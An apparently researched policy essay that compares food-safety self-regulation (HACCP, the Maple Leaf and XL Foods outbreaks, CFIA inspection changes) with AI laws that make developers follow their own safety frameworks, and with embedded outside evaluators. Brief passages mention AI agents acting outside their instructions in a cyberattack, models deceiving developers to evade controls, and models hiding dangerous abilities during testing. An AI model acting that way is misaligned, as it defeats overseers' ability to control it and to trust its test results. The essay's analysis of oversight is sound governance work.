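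CFIA's endorsement of the HACCP plan did not prevent the outbreak either. When the agency sent specialists to Bartor Road in September 2008, they found several biological, chemical and physical risks missing from the company's food safety plan, as well as structural damage in rooms where employees handled ready-to-eat meat. Maple Leaf's quality assurance team, outside auditors and CFIA inspectors had all missed many of the plant's structural problems before the outbreak.

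### Who was to blame

Weatherill blamed the company for missing the pattern in its results and CFIA for introducing CVS without enough planning, training or attention to *Listeria*. She also criticized Health Canada, which sets food safety standards. Its 2004 *Listeria* policy mentioned trend analysis without explaining it. According to Weatherill, Maple Leaf had followed that policy and gone beyond it. An inspector who saw each positive test followed by cleaning and a negative test might therefore have been satisfied too. A duty to report would probably have helped most if someone at CFIA had also been required to look at the results together.

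Maple Leaf's chief executive, Michael McCain, accepted responsibility but defended the inspectors. He called the outbreak "a failure to analyze test data that we weren't even obligated to collect". The regulations did not require the tests, though the company's own HACCP plan did.

Maple Leaf and CFIA gave different impressions of how accessible the results had been. The company told a House of Commons subcommittee in April 2009 that it ran 3,000 tests a year at Bartor Road and that the results were "continuously available to the CFIA". Manitoba Co-operator's *Listeria Warning Signs Missed* reported that the results were in a book that inspectors could easily check. Brian Evans, CFIA's executive vice-president, said the company had not provided the information to the inspector. These statements are compatible, since Weatherill found that inspectors never asked for the results and employees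 never volunteered them. After the outbreak began, Maple Leaf also failed at first to report the *Listeria* in its plant or hand over records of where it had sent its products.

Several people told Weatherill that CFIA had too few inspectors, but the information she received was too incomplete and contradictory for her to decide whether they were right. She recommended that CFIA hire outside experts to work out how many inspectors it needed. Maple Leaf supported a review of the agency's resources, according to Meat+Poultry.

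### XL Foods

The XL Foods plant in Brooks, Alberta, processed 35 percent of Canada's beef. In September 2012, investigators traced *E. coli* O157:H7 to its beef. CFIA issued 21 public alerts between 16 September and 20 October, eventually covering more than 1,800 products. The recall was the largest meat recall in Canadian history, and the industry estimated its losses at $16 million to $27 million.

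The government appointed three experts to review the case. They thought the contamination probably began with one heavily contaminated animal. According to Meat+Poultry, they concluded that the beef would not have left the plant if XL had properly analysed its *E. coli* tests, followed its own procedures and responded correctly in late August to "high event periods", when an unusually large share of samples test positive.

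Such a cluster suggests that a control has failed. If a plant normally finds the bacterium in 1 percent of its samples, five or more positives in a batch of 50 would happen by chance only about once in 7,000 batches. The plant should look for the cause. It should also suspect meat from the same period that tested negative, because each sample contains only a tiny part of the meat.

XL was also unprepared for a recall. Food Safety News' *Weak Food Safety Culture Led to XL Foods Recall, Review Finds* reported that the company had never practised one on anything like a realistic scale.

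The panel also criticized CFIA. Food in Canada's *Weak food safety culture at XL Foods and CFIA* (2013) reported that both the company and the agency were relaxed about food safety programmes, and that their staff at the plant had not always met their responsibilities. The inspector at Bartor Road covered seven plants, but XL had CFIA staff on site, so a lack of government presence is a poor explanation for the failures at XL. The inspectors there could notice problems but did not make the company follow its own procedures.

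### How common are such failures?

Both companies had test results that should have warned them, but neither analysed the results properly. The inquiries could establish this because they had access to people and records that outsiders rarely see. Weatherill's team held more than 100 interviews and meetings and received over five million pages of information. One well-documented case can show that a plant can satisfy its inspectors while a serious hazard persists.

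Two cases are much weaker evidence of how often this happens. If these were the only outbreaks of their kind from 2005, when HACCP became compulsory, through 2012, two in eight years would be statistically consistent with a long-run rate anywhere from one every 33 years to almost one a year.

The investigators studied these plants because people had fallen ill. Hundreds of other plants operated under the same rules, and some may have ignored similar patterns without causing an outbreak. To find out how dangerous ignoring such patterns was, CFIA would also have needed to examine test records from plants with no known illnesses.

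National listeriosis figures are poor evidence about company-written meat plans, because they include infections from every kind of food and were already rising before HACCP became compulsory. Reported cases in Canada rose from 85 in 2003 to 105 in 2005, 140 in 2007 and 239 in 2008. The Maple Leaf outbreak accounted for 57 of the 2008 cases, and an unrelated outbreak from Quebec cheese for another 38. Without those two outbreaks, there would have been about 144 cases in 2008, almost the same as the year before.

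### Reforms after the outbreaks

CFIA brought in a stricter *Listeria* policy in April 2009, and the government started a new programme to sample ready-to-eat meat and poultry, according to a House of Commons committee report. Weatherill thought the new controls still had gaps. They applied the same rules to dried sausages and hot dogs, although hot dogs are much more likely to contain *Listeria*, and they did not require plants to hold products until test results came back. Maple Leaf had started holding its products voluntarily.

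Weatherill made 57 recommendations, including that companies promptly tell inspectors about any threat to food safety without waiting to be asked. A reporting rule like this works best when companies must also test. If companies must report bad results but can choose whether to test, some may stop testing early, as some American meat plants did.

Six months after the report, critics complained in Quality Assurance Magazine that CFIA had not begun counting inspectors or overhauling CVS. In December 2011, the government said it had addressed all 57 recommendations (Flynn, 2011, *Canada Says Weatherill's 57 Food Safety Reforms Now in Place*). The XL recall began nine months later. It involved a different bacterium and a different kind of plant, so it does not prove that the *Listeria* reforms failed, but evidently not everyone had learned the lesson about analysing test results.

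After the XL review, the government announced teams that would make unannounced visits to federally inspected plants. According to Global News, they would assess both the companies' controls and the inspectors' work. This was a sensible response, because both had become lax at XL.

The inspectors' union thought CFIA was also cutting back on inspections. Its president, Bob Kingston, said in Food Safety News' *Canadian Union Says CFIA Budget Cuts Mean Fewer Meat Plant Inspections* (2015) that the agency had begun reducing them in northern Alberta to save money. He said a Calgary plant that had just recalled chicken because of *Listeria* was among the plants getting fewer inspections.

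Companies' duties have since grown. CFIA now tells food businesses they need a written preventive control plan, and CSCB's *New Policy* (2025) reported that CFIA expected poultry slaughter plants to start monitoring microbes on carcasses before chilling by December 2025. More testing gives inspectors more to check, but Bartor Road already had plenty of test results.

### The end of daily inspection at some plants

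On 1 October 2026, CFIA stopped daily inspections at meat plants that don't export to the United States. CP24's *Changes to inspection rules at food plants putting safety at risk* (2026), a Canadian Press story based on the agency's internal documents, reported the change in November. Plants that export to the United States still get daily inspections, because American rules require Canada's system to be equivalent to the American one.

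CFIA called the change a "reallocation" and "not a reduction". It said it would assign inspectors based on the risks of the food, each plant's compliance record, and regulatory and trade requirements. Plants with riskier activities or poor results would continue to get more inspectors. The agency is also putting about $30 million from its existing budget into the reorganization, which it says will pay for around 250 new inspection and oversight positions. Some of that work will cover food fraud, consumer protection and imports.

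The Agriculture Union, which represents the inspectors, called inspectors on the plant floor the "last line of defence" and warned of another outbreak like Maple Leaf's. Its president, Milton Dyck, said the government had replaced a clear written standard with a "black box", because CFIA had not explained how it would measure risk or how often inspectors would visit. The union has jobs at stake, and its *Jobs cuts at CFIA will lead to a food safety crisis* (2026) had already condemned cuts that the agency announced in January. But staff numbers had fallen by about 9 percent, from 6,833 in 2024 to 6,207 in March 2026.

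Maple Leaf is a weak example for the union, because CFIA's rules already required daily inspection in 2008. More visits would not have helped much unless inspectors had also looked at the test results. Fewer visits could still make matters worse, since inspectors at Bartor Road were already short of time.

The outbreak also raises a doubt about sending fewer inspectors to plants with good compliance records. Bartor Road had a good record, and Weatherill found a general belief that it needed minimal oversight. Under that approach, CFIA might have sent fewer inspectors there, though it could have counted sliced deli meat as a high-risk product.

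In a more recent outbreak, in 2024, *Listeria* in plant-based milks killed three people and made dozens more ill. Robertson and Baum (2025), in *Federal food-safety regulator launches inspection blitz after deadly listeria outbreak*, reported that CFIA had never checked the factory's *Listeria* procedures because it had rated the factory low risk. The agency then set out to inspect more than 2,400 licensed food plants that had never been inspected. This case supports spreading inspectors more evenly, and CFIA could use some of the time it saves at meat plants to inspect places like these. It also supports publishing how CFIA rates plants, so that outsiders can challenge mistakes like this one.

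CFIA says the exception for American exports reflects trade requirements, not a difference in safety standards. In an earlier evaluation of its meat programmes, CFIA said its safety work was the same for domestic and exported meat, apart from a few extra requirements for some countries. Whether a plant keeps its daily inspections now depends on where its meat is sold. If those inspections make meat safer, some Canadian customers have lost protection that American customers still have. If they do not, the American requirement uses inspectors who could do more good elsewhere.

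The split could help CFIA find out which is true. Exporting plants may be larger or better run, so the agency would need to compare how much each group changes from its own results before October 2026. It should rely on laboratory samples taken at the same rate in both groups, because inspectors who visit a plant less often will probably record fewer violations even if its meat is no safer.

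## Laws that make AI developers write and follow their own safety frameworks

California requires the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow safety frameworks, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. The European Union (EU) requires them to control severe risks and accepts a framework as one way to do so. In all three places, developers write their own frameworks and need nobody's approval to use them. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun letting outside evaluators work inside their companies, on terms that restrict what the evaluators can publish.

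### What a framework contains

A safety framework ties precautions to what a model can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a typical example. Among other risks, it covers the possibility that a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI tests for this with automated evaluations and then closer studies. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

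Words like "meaningful" and "sufficiently" leave the company a lot of room for interpretation, but a number can leave some too. Anthropic monitors how much AI is speeding up its own research, because people may struggle to supervise AI that builds its successors very quickly. In August 2026 it said publicly that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In a private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

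That is 1.5 percent short of two, a gap surely smaller than the error in such an estimate. Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

### The three laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies in full to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Their frameworks must cover ten subjects, including risk thresholds, precautions, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and risks from models that a company uses only internally.

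SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It lets developers choose their own tests, thresholds and precautions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, called this a "very light-touch approach" that requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage such risks.

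| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | In force; enforceable since August 2026 for new models, from 2027 for older ones |
| Who writes the framework | The developer | The developer | The developer, following the Code if it has signed |
| Approval before use | None | None | None |
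| What the developer publishes | Framework, changes to it, and a report on each new model | Framework and information on its models | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where needed to manage risk |
| What it reports to government | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; summaries of risks from internal use | Incidents within 72 hours; disclosure filings | Framework, model reports and serious incidents |
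| Outside checks | Not compulsory; the developer describes how it uses them | Not compulsory | Independent evaluators under the Code, with two exemptions |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general and Department of Financial Services | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

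An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030 and allowed penalties of up to $10 million. Legislators dropped the audits and cut the maximum to $1 million to answer opponents' concerns. That is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company the full law covers. The attorney general can seek a penalty for each violation, but the fines alone are unlikely to worry a large developer. A public finding that a company broke its safety promises could cost it more.

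California has since addressed auditing in separate laws. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that set standards for independent audits and assessments of AI (MLex, *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits*, 2026). One of them, SB 813, establishes a framework for such audits (Ramos, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Good standards would make an audit more useful, but they do not by themselves require a developer to commission one.

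New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. The amended law "closely tracks" California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It will require large developers to implement, publish and adhere to their frameworks, according to Davis Polk. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, leaving them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

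New York gave its Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules under the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This difference may matter more than the fines, because the department could add detail without waiting for the legislature.

The EU's AI Act directly requires companies with the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Independent experts prepared the Code of Practice to help companies show that they comply (Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025)). Signing it is voluntary, and companies that don't sign can show they comply in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025)).

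The Code is the only one of the three sets of rules that normally requires outsiders to test the models. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lets a signatory skip independent evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption could be important because few organisations can do these evaluations.

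### Changing the promise

A developer in California can rewrite its framework at any time. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. A company could therefore raise a threshold shortly before a model reached it, release the model, and tell the public afterwards, all without breaking its framework. Journalists and rivals would probably notice, which is some deterrent.

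SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a large developer is following its framework. It excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents can report dangers or violations to the attorney general, and their employer may not retaliate. Legislators removed contractors from this protection before passing the bill.

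The public sees much less about models that companies use only internally. Developers normally send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from this internal use every three months, but the public cannot obtain the summaries under the state's records law. Developers can also redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, although they must generally describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

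### Enforcement so far

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for "loss of control", and the group said it had failed to do so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

At the end of September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an ongoing investigation into a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The attack was one of several incidents that year in which AI agents acted outside their instructions.

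The California Attorney General sued OpenAI in mid-November. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit calls the company a public nuisance. Public nuisance is a much older legal claim than SB 53, so OpenAI could lose on it without a court deciding the penalty for violating a safety framework.

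The incidents also show a gap in SB 53's reporting rules. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death, bodily injury, or harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers and caused $50 million in damage but hurt nobody, its developer might have no duty to report it.

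The federal government may yet weaken the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)). An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but Congress could override them and courts could strike them down. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. By October 2026 companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that Trump had laid out, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

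### Evaluators inside the companies

Under a White House accord, companies including Anthropic pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff got company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Sizov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA that they can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in certain categories, such as customer data and model designs. METR can tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

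The first result came three weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace seen from March 2024 to October 2025. It estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI's contribution to research explained most of the acceleration. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

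A committee of the British Parliament asked for the full report. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf because the missing information could help other developers move faster. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial secrecy justified withholding the report from the public but not from legislators, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He has a point, because SB 53 already relies on officials to keep companies' internal risk summaries secret.

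*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers "No." METR's staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, as METR itself discloses, and Anthropic can withdraw their access at any time. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners have legal powers and don't depend on the bank's invitation. Still, METR's criticism of the "factor of 2" wording suggests some willingness to embarrass Anthropic.

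OpenAI announced more limited arrangements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine OpenAI's controls. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

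Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms:

- OpenAI approves the staff whom Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access.
- Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs.
- It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
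- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full report.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is probably the most serious limit, because the public already learns little about those models under SB 53. Transluce stresses that its access is not "employee-like", the level that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge, though he welcomes them and thinks OpenAI chose good partners.

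### The case for using developers' own frameworks

Supporters of these laws point out that developers know the most about their models, because they have the unreleased versions, the test results and many of the people who invented the tests. The California legislature wrote that policymakers could protect consumers while they "leverage industry expertise", and noted that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice. A law requiring something quite different might have discarded useful work.

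This is a good reason to let companies design the tests, but a weaker one for letting them choose the thresholds, because how much risk the public should accept is not a technical question.

Supporters also argue that detailed rules would soon be out of date. When Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, he said that regulation "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted this line in its July 2025 analysis of SB 53. A developer can revise its framework in weeks, while a legislature may need years to amend a law. SB 53 does contain one fixed technical number, the 10^26 operations that define a frontier model. Legislators were concerned that it would become outdated, so they required yearly advice on updating the law's definitions.

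Finally, a law can make a voluntary promise binding. Before SB 53, a company that ignored its own framework risked mainly its reputation. Now the attorney general can seek a penalty. The California Governor's Office (2025) presented this as one of the law's main benefits. Anthropic, which already had a framework, supported the bill, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

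The Midas Project's complaint suggests how this could work. OpenAI had publicly committed to publishing certain assessments, so an outside group could look for them and complain when it did not find them. Outsiders would find it much harder to check a promise about how carefully OpenAI tests a model before releasing it.

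## How far the food evidence applies to AI

Oversight under the new AI laws could fail in most of the ways HACCP oversight did, especially where officials never judge whether a company's plan is good enough. But the AI laws did not take work away from government inspectors, because AI developers had no government inspectors to begin with. The food evidence is therefore a better guide to how these laws could fail than to whether AI would be safer without them.

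### Earlier comparisons

Cary Coglianese, who co-wrote the 2003 paper on management-based regulation, has since applied the idea to AI. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that AI systems differ too much and change too quickly for fixed rules. They compare management-based regulation to a dog's leash, which leaves room to explore but only works if someone holds the other end.

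They cite HACCP as a success, relying on a 2017 study by Minor and Parrett. That study concerned FDA's rule for juice, which also sets a target for results by requiring processors to cut levels of the most resistant dangerous microbe 100,000-fold. The study is therefore weak evidence for plans without such a target, including most AI safety frameworks.

Coglianese and Crum warn that company plans may fail if firms just "go through the motions". They want audits and, for riskier tools, perhaps a regulator's approval of the plan. Food companies still have this problem. Nyarugwe and Gough (2026), in *From Compliance to Capability*, write that many organisations treat food safety mainly as a compliance exercise.

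Few writers on AI mention HACCP by name. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) lists it among techniques that developers could borrow, but cautions that it may be too simple for catastrophes in which many events interact. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), researchers on domestic AI safety usually draw analogies to nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance.

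*Mission critical* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023) discusses food alongside medicine and transport. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) praises the way farms, processors and governments each test milk, so that one can catch what another misses. But nobody seems to have compared the HACCP audits and outbreak inquiries with AI laws in any detail, so this comparison is a first attempt.

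Critics of the AI rules make some of the same complaints as critics of HACCP. According to a blog summary, *WSJ Opinion*, the economist Roland Fryer argued in the Wall Street Journal that current rules produce paperwork but no information about which firms are risky. He would offer companies a choice of regulatory tracks, designed so that each company's choice reveals how risky it is.

### Hazards left out of the plan

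In its HACCP plan, ConAgra treated *E. coli* O157:H7 as unlikely, and some seafood plans left out well-known toxins. AI frameworks may have similar gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody had identified before.

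These scores measure what the companies promise in the documents, not what they do, and California's law took effect afterwards. But the frameworks clearly concentrated on a few familiar categories of risk, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute rightly argues that risk management cannot prevent harms that nobody can know about in advance (HealthExec's *4 points crucial to the nimble regulation of GenAI*). But the food companies mostly left out hazards that specialists already knew about. Requiring companies to list every hazard they exclude, with reasons, would help with such omissions, provided that someone qualified reads the list.

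### Following a plan and having a good one

Meat inspectors had little say over a plant's plan, but they could check whether a chicken had cooled to 45°F in time. Officials may struggle to check even whether an AI developer has kept its promises. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" used about major decisions, including whether to pause development. They also note that it is unclear what would count as violating a framework under California's SB 53.

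SB 53 also doesn't require anyone to judge whether a developer's thresholds are strict enough. Legislators dropped a plan for yearly audits, but according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, those audits would only have assessed whether developers complied with their own protocols. Restoring them would still not require anyone to judge the thresholds. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, so someone would have had to judge the risk itself.

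A company can also change the plan. One meat plant moved control points out of its HACCP plan because inspectors kept finding violations at those points. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions of AI frameworks and found that 75 percent of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. For 64 percent of the material changes, the company did not explain in its own account what had changed and in which direction. That figure falls to 30 percent if a vague mention counts as disclosure.

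Companies also did not disclose 70 percent of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened one. An AI model did the first round of coding, and Zhu individually reviewed only about a third of the entries, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Companies may have weakened some commitments because they had better evidence about the risk. Readers can't judge this without knowing what changed, and neither California nor the EU requires an itemized list of changes.

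### Test results that stay inside the company

ConAgra and Maple Leaf both had test results that should have warned them, but inspectors either thought they could not use the results or never asked for them. AI developers hold even more of the relevant evidence. Brundage and colleagues say most outside assessments rely on public information and products. When a developer gives outsiders private information, it can usually influence what they study and publish. For example, Anthropic redacted METR's report.

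An AI model is easier to retest than meat in one respect. Testing uses up a meat sample, and the next carcass may have different bacteria on it. Evaluators can run the same test on an identical copy of a model as often as they like. But they need the developer's permission to test models it uses only internally, or versions without the usual safeguards.

Incident reports do not fully make up for this. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the EU wrote its definition of a "serious incident" for AI systems and never adapted it to the models inside them. LawAI thought only one part of the definition, serious harm to property or the environment, might plausibly cover the attack on Hugging Face. A near miss could fall outside the definition. The equivalent in food would be reporting illnesses but not positive *Listeria* tests.

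### Limits on results

After the Supreme Beef ruling, USDA could no longer close a grinder solely for failing *Salmonella* tests. Most AI law sets no limit on results comparable to the *Salmonella* standard. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compare AI with nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, where government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable and companies must show that they stay within it. They found that AI companies mostly govern themselves.

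Their clearest example comes from nuclear power. American reactor operators must show that a reactor's chance of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 per year. A hundred reactors at that limit would average about one such accident a century. No AI framework in Stelling and colleagues' study was nearly this precise, and all twelve companies scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would accept.

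Legislators cannot simply copy the nuclear number, because engineers understand how reactors fail much better than anyone understands how an advanced AI model might fail. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) found that international risk standards are often abstract, were not designed for frontier AI and change too slowly. A government could more easily start with limits on particular test results, as FSIS did with *Salmonella*. It should write the power to enforce those limits into the statute. USDA lost partly because it had relied on one word in a 1907 law.

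### Too few inspectors

FDA had too few people to visit thousands of seafood companies. California's law covers only about five to eight companies, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Ten full-time examiners for each would total 50 to 80 people, a tiny fraction of FSIS's workforce.

Expertise will be harder to find than money. FSIS had thousands of inspectors but few people qualified to assess the science in a HACCP plan. Brundage and colleagues point out that governments often cannot match private salaries for technical specialists, and favour private auditors under public oversight. One reasonable worry, raised in an article in The Dispatch, is that leaving the work to private bodies would give governments less reason to keep up with the technology themselves.

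### Pilots that become rules

FSIS extended its inspection pilot to most of the poultry industry without running a proper controlled trial. Legislators turned voluntary AI frameworks into legal duties without any pilot, before anyone had shown that the frameworks reduced risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) did cite evidence that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. The lack of testing matters less than it did in food, because the AI laws did not replace any existing inspection.

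The arrangements that place outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI are closer to the poultry pilot, because the companies volunteered, chose their evaluators and set many of the terms. Before a legislature copies these arrangements, someone should test how well they detect problems. For example, organisers could hide 20 known flaws in a test model and its safety records, then have company staff and the outside evaluators search separately. If staff found 15 and the evaluators found 6, the evaluators would need more time or access.

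### Where AI is different

Food regulators had several advantages over AI regulators. They knew the main hazards, could measure bacteria, and had inspectors who could stop a production line. California can seek a fine after a violation, but the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that technology firms often treat fines as an ordinary business expense. Drug companies have a stronger reason to comply, because they can't sell a drug until the regulator approves it.

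*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) goes further, stating that no institution can compel a frontier laboratory to delay or withdraw a model. That claim is now too strong for Europe. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses. FSIS's record suggests that such a power is not enough, since the agency put on hold nearly all the suspensions GAO examined.

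The main difference in AI's favour is that there was no government inspection for company safety frameworks to replace, so even a weak duty to follow a framework adds some oversight. That duty could still do harm if it replaced stronger rules that legislators would otherwise have passed.

With so few AI companies to oversee, a regulator could afford to supervise each one closely but would have difficulty comparing them. FSIS could rank hundreds of chicken plants by their *Salmonella* results and concentrate on the worst. With perhaps eight developers building different systems, an official can't learn much from an average. Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies judge their own risk partly against competitors, so standards could slip at every company without any of them looking unusual.

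Harm from AI is also harder to count. Researchers struggle to tell whether inspection reforms helped even with an illness as common as *Salmonella* infection, and an AI catastrophe might happen once or never. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1 percent a year, ten years would pass without one about 90 percent of the time. At 5 percent a year, the figure would be about 60 percent. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that safety frameworks worked, and regulators would have to rely on near misses, test results and smaller incidents.

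### Writing an AI threshold as a critical limit

OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological weapons depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help, and it has no numerical cutoff like the 45°F limit for chilling chicken.

A developer could make the AI threshold similarly precise by giving two groups of novices a harmless task that needs the same laboratory skills as a dangerous one. One group would use ordinary reference material, and the other would also have the model. The critical limit might be a completion rate 10 percentage points higher in the group with the model.

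Suppose 10 out of 100 people succeed without the model and 15 out of 100 succeed with it. The measured rise of 5 points is below the limit, but with groups this small, the true effect could be anywhere from a 4-point fall to a 14-point rise. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the range would narrow to a rise of 0.4 to 9.6 points. The limit should therefore apply to the top of the range, because otherwise a developer could pass by running a small study.

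If a model crosses the limit, its safeguards need to meet a measurable standard. Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing each level of risk with such a standard of protection. Testing whether safeguards meet the standard is also hard. If testers fail to get past the safeguards in 300 attempts, the true success rate could still be about 1 percent. At that rate, someone making 100 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance could be higher because attackers learn from their failures.

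The table compares what an outside checker would need in each case. The AI column draws on Brundage and colleagues' list of the kinds of access auditors might require.

| Question | Chilling a chicken | Testing an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Is the limit in the right place? | Studies of how bacteria grow at different temperatures | Evidence linking the test to real harm, and a list of dangers it does not cover |
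| Does the test work? | Thermometer calibration records | Tasks, scoring rules and a version of the model with few safeguards |
| Did the company report everything? | Temperature logs, compared with direct observation | Complete logs, including abandoned and repeated tests |
| Did it test the right product? | Birds chosen at random from the line | Records showing which version it tested, released and used internally |
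| What happened after a bad result? | Log of corrective actions | Decision records, internal messages and staff interviews |

The checker needs a version of the model with few safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer can look less capable than it is. Stelling and colleagues also mention that a model might deliberately hide a dangerous ability during testing. Ruling that out is much harder than calibrating a thermometer.

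Whether the limit is set in the right place is probably the hardest thing to check. Scientists know roughly how fast *Salmonella* multiplies in warm meat, but nobody knows how many more attacks would follow a 10-point rise in a model's score on a laboratory task. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that many frameworks do not explicitly link a model's capabilities to their real-world effects. Without that link, a developer could meet its limit and still not know whether the model was safe to release.

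### Safeguards the food record supports

None of the safeguards below is backed by strong experimental evidence. Some address a failure that auditors documented in detail, while others are supported only by suggestive results.

| Safeguard | Evidence from food | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified officials review the plan and the hazards it leaves out | After expert reviews of 59 plants, FSIS suspended or threatened 20 and told 24 to reassess their plans | Experts are scarce, and Canada's endorsement of Maple Leaf's plan did not prevent the outbreak |
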